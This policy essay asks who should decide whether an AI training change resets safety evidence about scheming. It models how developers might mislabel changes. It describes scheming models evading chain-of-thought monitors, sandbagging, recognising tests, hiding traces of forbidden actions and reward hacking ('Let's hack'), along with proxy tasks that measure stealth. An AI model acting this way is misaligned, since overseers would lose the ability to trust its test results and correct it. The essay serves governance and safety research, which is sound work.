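# Who should decide when an AI training change is big enough to reset safety evidence, and how the decision can be gamed

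## What a change of training paradigm does to evidence about scheming

A paradigm-change trigger is a proposed rule for companies that build advanced AI models. If a company changes the basic method by which its models get their abilities and dispositions, it must stop relying on earlier safety evidence until it has re-established that evidence for the new method. The rule matters most for evidence about scheming, in which an AI system appears to comply while covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The rule also needs a decider, a person or body with the final say on whether a change is incremental or amounts to a new method.

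Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a vast body of text. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. For some years this was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rated answers and the developer adjusted the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on written reasoning. The model writes out a chain of thought before it answers or acts, and training rewards it when the final result is right. Each of these recipes is a training paradigm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) already treat the move from human feedback to written reasoning as a change of paradigm in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors at OpenAI,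 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

Safety evidence is the test results, audits and arguments a developer uses to show that a model's risk is acceptable. A safety case organises this evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot carry out this harmful task". Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

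A change of training rarely makes earlier evidence false, but that evidence may no longer support claims about the model now in use. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power face a milder version of this problem. As Lee and colleagues explain, systems in those fields follow a specification and behave predictably, and a safety justification largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after they have trained it, so they have no specification for judging how large a design change was.

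### Why evidence about scheming depends on the training method

A scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever it might be under test, so a developer would see roughly the same good behaviour whether or not the model was scheming. Good test results are therefore evidence against scheming only when combined with a further assumption. The developer may assume that the model lacks the skill to scheme successfully, that its chain of thought would reveal a plan, or that it will resemble earlier models from the same training recipe that showed no sign of scheming. Each of these is partly an assumption about what a particular way of training tends to produce.

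The chain of thought is the clearest case. Korbak and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on written reasoning as rewarding only the final answer, so training shapes the reasoning only to help reach that answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would penalise in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave. Models that exploited flaws in their tests or rewards have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch this, so a clean record is some evidence against scheming, though it is weaker on easy tasks, which the model can complete without writing its steps down. This evidence also depends on a property of current training that Korbak and colleagues call fragile.

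Rerunning the old tests on the new model is enough for many hazards, but not for scheming. If the worry is whether a model can write working malware, a new test measures that directly. A new test for scheming produces new results, but it doesn't establish the assumption needed to interpret them. If the new training method has weakened the connection between what the model writes and how it makes decisions, harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than it was before, and evaluators can't tell this from the transcript.

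### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro based on an inability argument, which is meant to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its goals were bad. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case from outside the company and set out its two branches in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

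One branch holds that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals depart from its developer's intentions, would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without detection. Situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about one's own deployment and use them. The other branch holds that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. Writing H for severe harm through scheming, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient awareness, the argument runs:

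- H requires both S and A.
- The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
- Therefore the model cannot bring about H.

The inference is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether the premises are true. To support the premise that both abilities are required, Google DeepMind relied on published literature and its own threat modelling, including an analogy with staff. The analogy was that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. To support the premise that the model lacked the abilities, Google DeepMind used proxy tasks, which are artificial exercises that stand in for real situations. Five tasks tested stealth. In one, the model had to cover the traces of a forbidden action, and in another it had to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor missed it. Eleven more tested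 awareness, and in nine of those the model could finish its job only if it realised that it had to edit a configuration file. Google DeepMind took the model's weak results overall as evidence that it lacked the abilities.

A change of training could undermine any premise of this argument, even though none of them mentions a training paradigm. Most directly, a later model could acquire both abilities. Barrett and colleagues observe that developers are working towards this anyway, because a model that plans creatively and understands its surroundings is a more useful product. The premise about oversight could also fail. Google DeepMind acknowledged that a model might act too fast for its overseers, or write code they could not follow, and so need less stealth than a human would. It also acknowledged that the test scores might understate the model's ability because of poor prompting, later improvements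 in the software around the model, or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

The case also had an expiry date. Google DeepMind extended it to "immediate successors" within four months, but the reviewers found this boundary informal and not tied to any measurable criterion. A change of training paradigm would probably undermine this extension more than any other part of the case. Google DeepMind sets its internal alert thresholds expecting that, if a model stays below them, models developed before the next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level either. That is reasonable while capability grows in small steps along a known path. But a new training method is one of the more likely causes of a large step, and it could arrive before the four months end as easily as after.

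### Models that keep learning after release

Continual learning would weaken old evidence more than a new model generation does. Today a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. Test results are informative because people use the same model that was tested. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates continual learning with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change after release whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, the weights differ from those the evaluators tested, even though nobody decided to release a new version.

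The memory features in existing assistants work differently. They add text, such as a user's name or an old conversation, to the model's input without changing its weights, and a developer can delete a harmful document. Removing a harmful pattern from the weights is much harder, and no one knows how to do it reliably. The results of safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else, so ordinary learning could overwrite them.

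Some of the drift in the example is mundane. Users who push back against a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from user satisfaction could come to refuse less and less. The model might also learn to recognize tests by features such as formal phrasing or systematic probing, and behave more cautiously when it meets them, which bears directly on scheming. Frequent re-testing would not fix this, because a model that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests.

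CodeBot is a thought experiment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for the most capable models and might still be some way off. But a weaker form of the problem is already common. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and can change without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the configuration it assessed.

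Continual learning is hard to cover with a paradigm-change trigger because it has no natural boundaries. A rule based on discrete changes of method would fire when the developer first switched continual learning on, but not during the million updates that followed, any of which might move the model further from its tested state. The Initiative lists a drift bound as one possible response. This would require the deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would force a new evaluation if it moved too far. Nobody has yet fully developed such a measure.

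### Candidate changes and the evidence at stake

The other change developers might make is to have models reason in internal states. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information upward through a stack of layers to compute each word. Nothing can flow from a later layer back to an earlier one within a single pass, so to reuse an intermediate result at the bottom of the stack, the model has to write it out as text and read it back in. Korbak and colleagues infer that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought at some point, so monitors have something to read on hard tasks. Researchers have experimented with architectures that instead carry out long reasoning in continuous internal states, and such a model might never need to write its reasoning out as text.

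The table sets out the three candidates and the evidence that each would weaken.

| Change | What becomes different | Evidence it would undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on written reasoning, added to training on human feedback | Correct outcomes supply much of the training pressure that human-written or human-rated text used to supply | Test results and track records from models of the older type; with enough of this training, perhaps also the legibility of the chain of thought |
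| Reasoning in internal states | The model no longer has to write down its intermediate steps | Results that depend on reading or monitoring the chain of thought |
| Continual learning | The weights change during use | Results obtained on a fixed set of weights, including behavioural tests and maps of the model's internal mechanisms |

The change in the top row has already happened. It made the record of older models a poorer guide to newer ones, but it also gave developers the chain of thought as a source of evidence. Earlier models could be prompted to show their reasoning, but that reasoning was less trustworthy because it came under the same pressure to look harmless as any other output. A reset can therefore add evidence as well as remove it. The chain of thought may still become harder to read. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models under outcome-based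 rewards drifted away from legible English.

Internal-state reasoning would do narrower damage. It would remove the evidence from the chain of thought, but an inability argument like Google DeepMind's would formally still hold if the developer repeated the tests and the model still failed them. Continual learning has the broadest effect because the model keeps changing, so no result refers to a fixed system. The damage does not depend on the amount of engineering involved. A developer that starts to reward or penalise the chain of thought directly makes only a modest adjustment to an existing recipe, but may spoil the same evidence that a new architecture would. A trigger defined purely by paradigm could miss that adjustment. Defining the trigger by which evidence a change undermines would catch it, but would require much more judgement from the decider.

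### Existing triggers

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), re-assessment depends on whether a later version of a model counts as a "substantial modification". The company judges this by gains in capability and by whether those gains could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The rule does not refer to training paradigm, so a model that reasoned in internal states but scored the same on every benchmark would not clearly meet the test, even though the monitoring evidence would be lost. Other rules for AI rely on capability thresholds or on the amount of computation used in training, and neither directly measures whether old evidence still applies. Experience with these rules is still the closest guide to how a decision-maker would apply a rule triggered by a change of paradigm, so arguments about such a rule have to rely partly on analogy.

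### What the label is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% probability of scheming before any testing, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The developer then gathers evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/10, meaning that a scheming model is one-tenth as likely as an honest one to produce the observed results. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 90, or a probability of about 1.1%.

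Now the developer changes its training method, and there is an even chance that the old evidence does not carry over to the new model. If it carries over, the probability is still 1.1%. If it does not, the probability is back at 10%. The average of the two is about 5.5%. More generally, with d for the probability that the evidence fails to carry over:

probability of scheming = (1 − d) × 1.1% + d × 10%

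Classifying the change as incremental sets d to zero, and the developer reports a risk of 1.1%. Classifying it as new sets d to one, and the developer reports 10% until fresh evidence comes in. If d is really one half, the risk estimate should be about 5.5%, so the first label understates it by about 4.5 percentage points and the second overstates it by about the same amount. A developer that wants to keep its old evidence therefore has a reason to call the change incremental. If it has promised to release nothing with a risk above 3%, it can release the model under the "incremental" label but not under the "new" one, even though a doubt of little more than one in five about the old evidence would put the estimate over the limit.

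This calculation assumes that the new method is no more likely than the old one to produce a scheming model. If the starting probability under the new method were 20%, the even-chance figure would be about 11%, which is higher than the 10% the developer started with before any testing. The result also depends on how strong the old evidence was. If the starting probability is 10% but the likelihood ratio is 1/2 instead of 1/10, the same even chance raises the figure only from 5.3% to 7.6%. The label therefore matters most to a developer whose old evidence was strong.

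## What a developer gains by calling a change incremental or new

If a developer classifies its own training changes, calling one "incremental" lets it avoid the expense and delay of gathering new evidence, and the risk that the results are bad. Calling the change "new" can free the developer from promises it made about an older kind of model, so developers won't always favour the same label.

### Savings from the "incremental" label

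Gathering new evidence need not mean repeating the whole evaluation. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on how far test results carry over to new settings, lets evaluators reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about parts of a system that have not changed. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence once the tested version changes materially. For scheming, re-establishing the assumptions behind the tests would take the most work, and with some training methods a developer might not know how to do it at all.

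Under the EU's AI Act, labeling a change to a high-risk system a "substantial modification" already brings a delay. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the label covers unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new, so its provider must complete a fresh conformity assessment and wait for a new certificate. Companies can try to avoid the label by changing how they modify a system as well as how they describe the change. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company adapting another firm's system could steer it with text prompts instead of training it further, then argue that the modification was not substantial, even if the effect was the same.

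A developer could also split a large training change across several releases so that no single step looks large. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a related problem with measuring risk: if developers compare each model with the riskiest ones already available, every release can appear to add little risk while the total becomes unacceptable.

A developer that relies on old evidence can also avoid running tests whose results might stop a launch. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, OpenAI pulled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after deciding that the model failed to meet safety standards.

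### Commitments the "new" label can shed

Many promises in safety frameworks are if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer committing to add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. A change of training method could put a model outside the wording of such a promise. For example, a developer might promise to withhold any model whose chain of thought its monitors cannot follow. If it later builds a model that reasons in internal states and classifies that model as a new kind of system, it can argue that the promise never applied.

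The less a commitment demands, the less a developer gains by escaping it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 10% on its policy for halting development, because the framework promised only a review before external deployment. Its developer would gain little by escaping such a vague promise.

A developer also gains little from the label if it can change the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework published in February 2026, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the framework. A critic replying to it on the forum LessWrong objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. If that is right, the developer gains no more from the "new" label than it would lose by amending its framework openly. Open amendment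 does attract attention. California's AI safety law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

### A payoff model

The incentives fit into a short inequality. Let

- E be the cost of gathering new safety evidence;
- D be the cost of the delay;
- p be the chance of a bad finding, and B its cost to the developer;
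- V be the value to the developer of the commitments that "new" would shed;
- q be the chance that someone exposes a false label;
- F be the penalty, and R the lost reputation, including lost customers and lawsuits.

Suppose the training change really is new. Calling it new costs the developer E + D + pB and gains it V. Calling it incremental costs q(F + R) on average. A developer that cares only about money therefore prefers the false label when

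E + D + pB − V > q(F + R)

If the change is really incremental, the developer gains by falsely calling it "new" when V exceeds E + D + pB by more than the expected loss from exposure.

The delay from gathering new safety evidence can by itself cost a developer more than a fine for a false label. Suppose the evidence takes four weeks to gather and a late release costs the developer 1% of its revenue over those weeks. At an annual rate of $40 billion, four weeks of revenue is about $3.1 billion, so the delay costs about $31 million. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) gives California's maximum fine as $1 million per violation. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, one fine would cost less than a single day of the delay. A false label might involve several violations, but it would take more than thirty maximum fines to match the $31 million. The California Legislature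 cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, but a single $10 million fine would also have cost less than the delay.

The $40 billion figure comes from Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, an August 2026 article citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources. It is a run rate, which projects a full year from a shorter period. By September the rate was about $50 billion, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported no growth over the next two months. At $50 billion, the same delay costs about $38 million.

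The 1% matters much more, and it is an assumption. It is too high if customers wait for the release and then buy as much as they would have otherwise. It could be far too low. The data vendor TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimated that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 13.4% in the four weeks around the rollout of GPT-6 Astra, from $44.5 billion to $50.4 billion. If the release caused the whole rise, delaying it by four weeks would have cost about $460 million. That is probably an overestimate, since revenue was growing anyway, and the vendor's figure for late November is about $6 billion above the one EconoTimes reported.

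### Reputation, lawsuits and blocked releases

The other terms can reverse the result. Add three more invented figures to the $31 million delay:

- New evidence costs $5 million.
- There is a 10% chance of a bad finding, which would block the release for six months. At 1% of revenue, that block costs $200 million, so its expected cost is $20 million.
- There is a 20% chance that someone exposes a false label.

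With no commitments to shed, the "incremental" label saves $56 million. The table compares that saving with several possible consequences of exposure.

| Consequence of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected cost at 20% | Does the false label pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $0.2 million | Yes |
| Fine and a six-month block on the release | $201 million | $40 million | Yes, by about $16 million |
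| Fine and a loss of 1% of one year's revenue | $401 million | $80 million | No |
| Fine and a 1% fall in an $852 billion company valuation | About $8.5 billion | About $1.7 billion | No |

The break-even loss of reputation is about $280 million, or 0.7% of a year's revenue. A developer could plausibly lose that much if business customers stopped trusting its safety claims. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a formal model to show why customers might care. Companies that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. But a false label hurts sales only if customers find out and mind, and a 20% chance of that may be too high an estimate for a detail of training that few people outside the company can see.

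Lawsuits could cost more than lost sales. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading statements. The $852 billion in the table is Business Today's figure for OpenAI's valuation. A fall in that valuation would hurt shareholders before it hurt the company, but executives and staff often hold shares too.

A blocked release can work in either direction. If the block follows a bad test result, it gives the developer a reason to avoid testing. If it follows the exposure of a false label, it gives the developer a reason to be honest. Suppose both blocks last six months and the other assumptions stay the same. Ignoring the fine and the cost of evidence, the break-even chance of exposure is the length of the delay divided by the length of the block, plus the chance of a bad finding:

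q = 4/26 + 0.10 ≈ 25%

The value of the release cancels out, so this figure is the same for a modest product and a very profitable one. A fixed fine becomes less of a deterrent as revenue grows. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the current cap with an earlier bill that capped penalties at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that cost were $1 billion and the chance of exposure 20%, the maximum penalties would have expected values of $20 million and $60 million. Only the second would exceed the $56 million saving.

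### One model under two labels

Separate clauses often govern safety evidence and commitments. A developer could then call the same model incremental under the evidence clause and new under the commitments clause, rather than choosing one label for both, as assumed so far. The next table uses the $56 million saving, assumes that shedding the commitments is worth $40 million to the developer, and leaves out penalties.

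| Label for evidence | Label for commitments | Developer's net position |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Incremental | $0 |
| New | New | −$16 million |
| Incremental | New | +$40 million |
| New | Incremental | −$56 million |

When a single label covers both evidence and commitments, a developer that honestly calls a change "new" must pay for new evidence, but it recovers part of that cost by dropping its old commitments. If dropping them were worth more than $56 million, the developer would choose "new" without any threat of punishment. With separate labels, the developer can keep the old evidence and still drop the old commitments. The combination in the bottom row protects the public most and costs the developer most. A consistency rule, which requires one classification for both purposes, would rule out both the profitable combination and the protective one.

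The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), uses "model" in two senses, which a developer could exploit. The word generally means all the versions that together create a risk, but when a developer compares models, it means a single version. Both definitions are reasonable, since a risk assessment should cover versions without safeguards, while a comparison needs one definite object. The code does not require developers to publish a summary report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. A developer might present an update as another version of a model it has already assessed, then treat it as a separate model to claim this exemption.

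Under California's law, a developer gains less by calling a model "modified" instead of "new". According to the text in AGORA, the law requires the same transparency report for a new frontier model and for a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer can avoid the report only by claiming that a modification is not substantial, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides what is substantial.

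Each half of the double label has some evidence behind it, but from different companies. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google applied an older model's evaluations to an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode, and that xAI argued a limit on dishonesty did not apply to a model designed for coding. She does not describe a company using both arguments for one model, so the full double label is still a hypothetical risk.

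### Deliberate gaming and motivated judgement

The payoff model describes deliberate gaming, in which a developer knows that a change is new but calls it incremental. A wrong label can also come from motivated judgement, when staff sincerely reach the convenient answer because they looked harder for reasons to support it.

Karnofsky, who had worked full-time on Anthropic's policy since January 2025, describes how its old version created such pressure. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed either of two high capability thresholds, one for weapons and one for automated AI research, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down even if its competitors did not. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to prepare strong enough safeguards by then without a pause or something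 close to one. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. Even so, he writes, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls."

Karnofsky's description of the pressure is fairly strong evidence, because he saw it from inside and it does not flatter his employer. But it was also one of his arguments for the new policy, which gave him a reason to emphasise it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from outside the company, lists the same incentive among the justifications for the rewrite. Karnofsky's view that the pressure led to no unreasonable decisions is weaker evidence, since people usually find their own motivated judgements reasonable. One LessWrong critic also pointed to financial conflicts of interest. Karnofsky was writing about capability thresholds, but a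 paradigm-change trigger that developers declare themselves would put staff in much the same position, because their own judgement would decide whether the company faced a large burden.

A small shift in judgement could be enough to change a release decision. In the earlier example, the limit is 3%. If the developer's staff think there is a 30% chance that the old evidence no longer applies, the estimate is about 3.8% and the model stays unreleased. If they settle on 20%, the estimate is about 2.9% and the release can go ahead. An outsider would struggle to show that 20% was unreasonable.

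Penalties have less effect on this kind of error. California's ban on misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so it doesn't penalize a sincere and defensible mistake. A larger fine might deter deliberate lying without preventing convenient mistakes.

Karnofsky prefers to reduce what a developer loses by answering honestly. He expects staff to describe risks more candidly when a bad answer does not automatically trigger a pause. He also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but neglect its purpose, and that compliance work can divert safety staff from more important tasks. In the payoff model, his remedy lowers B, the developer's loss from a bad finding, but the finding no longer forces the developer to stop.

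### Reasons to declare too much

Developers benefit from claiming novelty in their marketing. If a company advertises a breakthrough to customers but tells a regulator that little has changed, outsiders can spot the contradiction. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google about new safety evaluations after the updated Deep Think scored more than twice as high on a reasoning benchmark as the model Google had evaluated. This check is limited because "new" in an advertisement may refer to a new product whose training hasn't changed.

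Staff may also object, since the people who ran the training know what changed. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's law forbids company rules that stop covered employees from disclosing information when they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or endangers the public. The EU code commits its signatories not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. If such protections raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 30%, the expected cost of a fine and a six-month block would rise from $40 million to $60 million, and the false label in the worked example would no longer pay. But the California Legislature removed contractors from the state's protections, and an employee who merely disagrees with a borderline classification may have no clear violation to report.

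Some developers adopt stricter safeguards than the evidence requires. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the relevant risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He describes the ASL-3 protections against misuse as ambitious but achievable, and the requirements at higher thresholds as not close to achievable. Anthropic therefore took the cautious view when it could meet the requirements that followed, and felt pressure to take the convenient view when caution would have meant a pause. This fits the payoff model, although it is only one company's experience.

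## The case for letting the developer decide

Under self-declaration, the company that trained a model decides whether the training change was incremental or new. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already make a similar decision under their safety frameworks when they judge whether an updated model needs a new assessment. None of the three companies argues at length in its framework for keeping that decision in-house, but their remarks on testing, speed, definitions and secrecy together make a serious case for it.

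### Inside knowledge and speed

A developer knows far more about its training than anyone outside. A model passes through many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and outsiders usually see only the one the company releases. Google DeepMind typically examines checkpoints after each round of post-training, the training that follows pretraining, to see how much they differ from the last one it fully assessed. It considers a checkpoint's origin, size, benchmark scores and the kinds of data it handles, and an outside tester would have little of this information beyond the scores.

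The facts that matter most for judging whether a model is scheming may be the hardest for outsiders to see. For example, training that rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought would weaken the chain of thought as evidence. The engineers who ran the training can look up whether this happened, while an outsider with only the model's transcripts would have to guess.

A developer can also decide quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company evaluated an upcoming model, Astra, over a few days in August 2026. The company concluded one night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day. Outside review is slower. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company asks external reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days. A release need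 not wait for that review, but if it did, a 30-day wait would be slightly longer than the four weeks that cost $31 million in the earlier example. Releases are also becoming more frequent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes this to advances in reasoning, which can unlock new capabilities with less training than "the previous paradigm" needed.

Speed is a good reason to let the developer decide on routine updates, but a weaker one for a change of paradigm. A company normally plans a new training method well before it has a model to release, so it could ask an outside decider to classify the change then. The decision would become urgent only if the effect of a change emerged late, for example if a modest adjustment turned out to make the chain of thought unreadable.

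### Outdated definitions and trade secrets

Anthropic's recent experience shows how quickly a definition can fail. In February 2026, the company rewrote its framework's threshold for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research. Readers found the new wording ambiguous because "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers, so in April the company specified capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). In July it revised the threshold again, deciding that a model would not cross it if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

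A company can correct its own wording within weeks, while a legislature that had enacted the February text might take years to correct it. Supporters of self-declaration therefore favour laws that require developers to write their own definition and follow it. California's law partly works this way, since it leaves each developer to decide what counts as a substantial modification. Anthropic gives a similar reason for avoiding detailed rules in its own framework. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify which evaluations would settle whether a model has passed a risk threshold. The company instead asks for strong arguments that a system is safe, and concedes that two parties might disagree widely about what a good argument looks like.

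A developer that can fix its own definition of a paradigm change can also loosen it, and could do so shortly before a release that would otherwise have met it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The remaining argument for letting the developer decide is that it protects trade secrets. Training methods are valuable, and a full public explanation of why a change was incremental might reveal them to competitors. Anthropic says it may redact its training methodologies from public risk reports, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its published results to protect intellectual property.

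This is a good argument against publishing everything, but not against letting an outsider decide. Under Anthropic's own procedure for external review, which it calls an experiment, reviewers get the risk report with almost nothing removed and must not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. The company's worry about leaks is not just an excuse for keeping outsiders away, since in July 2026 it also stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees.

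### What prompts a new assessment today

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version needs another only if the company finds a "substantial modification", which it judges by gains in capability. It treats two checkpoints as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Reinforcement learning usually comes after that run, so the move from human feedback to written reasoning could have happened within a single model under this definition. That move would probably have prompted a new assessment anyway, because reasoning models scored so much higher, but a change that altered how a model reasons without raising its scores would not prompt one.

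This gap matters more because of a provision on misalignment that Google DeepMind added in April 2026. The provision applies to models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control. Google DeepMind can still accept the risk from such a model if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities, or behavioral tendencies, needed to do so. A training change is most likely to invalidate evidence about propensities, but the test for whether a new assessment is needed concerns capabilities.

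OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability ..." and whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release externally, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. If a model has stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI also reassesses a model after a significant change in deployment conditions that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", which is close to a paradigm-change trigger. If that clause also covered changes in training method, it would achieve much of what the proposed rule is meant to achieve.

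In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Under the framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. A new training paradigm could be one of those conditions, although the framework does not list it or commit OpenAI to publishing the record.

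Anthropic once had a numerical trigger. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company carried out a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in that way. It defined this as either of two things:

- a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute;
- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

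Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. If a developer doubles its computation and also finds algorithms that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to track this figure during pretraining, though it called the method for doing so an open research question. It had no comparable measure for fine-tuning, so it used a six-month rule instead. Because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the rule based on a fourfold rise in effective compute gave little warning of a new kind. The six-month rule would have caught one eventually, without anyone at the company having to decide whether the training method was new.

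Anthropic's current trigger has no numerical threshold. The company publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. There is still a time-based requirement, in a different form, because Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months.

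| Company | What prompts a new assessment | Who decides | Role of training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a later version with material gains in capability that could undermine the case for accepting its risk | Google DeepMind, which names no officer or committee; an unnamed "governance function" accepts the remaining risk | A checkpoint's origin is one input; versions from one foundational run count as one model |
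| OpenAI | A deployment that might reach a capability threshold without an existing safeguards report to cover it | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, settles unclear cases; senior leadership decides on safeguards | No separate trigger; fine-tuned versions of models below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no further measures |
| Anthropic | A significantly more capable model, plus a report every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | No separate trigger; training methods appear among the grounds for redaction |

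Suppose again that a developer modifies a released model to reason in internal states, and its benchmark scores don't change. Google DeepMind's rule would probably miss the change, and OpenAI could argue that the model had no plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. Anthropic would not have to analyse the model immediately, but would have to cover it in its next periodic report, within about six months. It could analyse the model together with similar ones if it justified the grouping, but deciding whether the models were similar would raise much the same question as deciding whether the change was incremental.

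### Publishing the classification with reasons

In a stronger version of self-declaration, the developer sets its criteria in advance and publishes each classification with the reasons for it. A named officer signs each published statement, and the company or the officer is liable if it is false.

The reasons matter more than the label. Imagine that a developer changes its reinforcement learning and calls the change incremental. It publishes three reasons:

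- The new model comes from the same foundational training run as the old one.
- Nobody rewarded or penalised the chain of thought during training.
- In tests with planted misbehaviour, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught 94% of cases, compared with 95% for the old model.

"This change is incremental" is an opinion, and California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect an officer who signed it. But the three reasons are factual claims, so if the training logs showed a penalty on the chain of thought, the officer would have signed a false statement, and an investigator would know which record to ask for. Having to sign also gives one person a strong motive to read the logs first.

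Publishing the developer's reasons would deter false labels mainly by making exposure more likely. In the earlier example of a fine and a six-month block, a false label stops being profitable once the chance of exposure passes about 28% ($56 million divided by $201 million). The example assumed a 20% chance, so publication would have to raise it by about eight percentage points. It might well do so if many employees could compare the published reasons with the logs, but probably not if only a handful of people knew how the company had trained the model.

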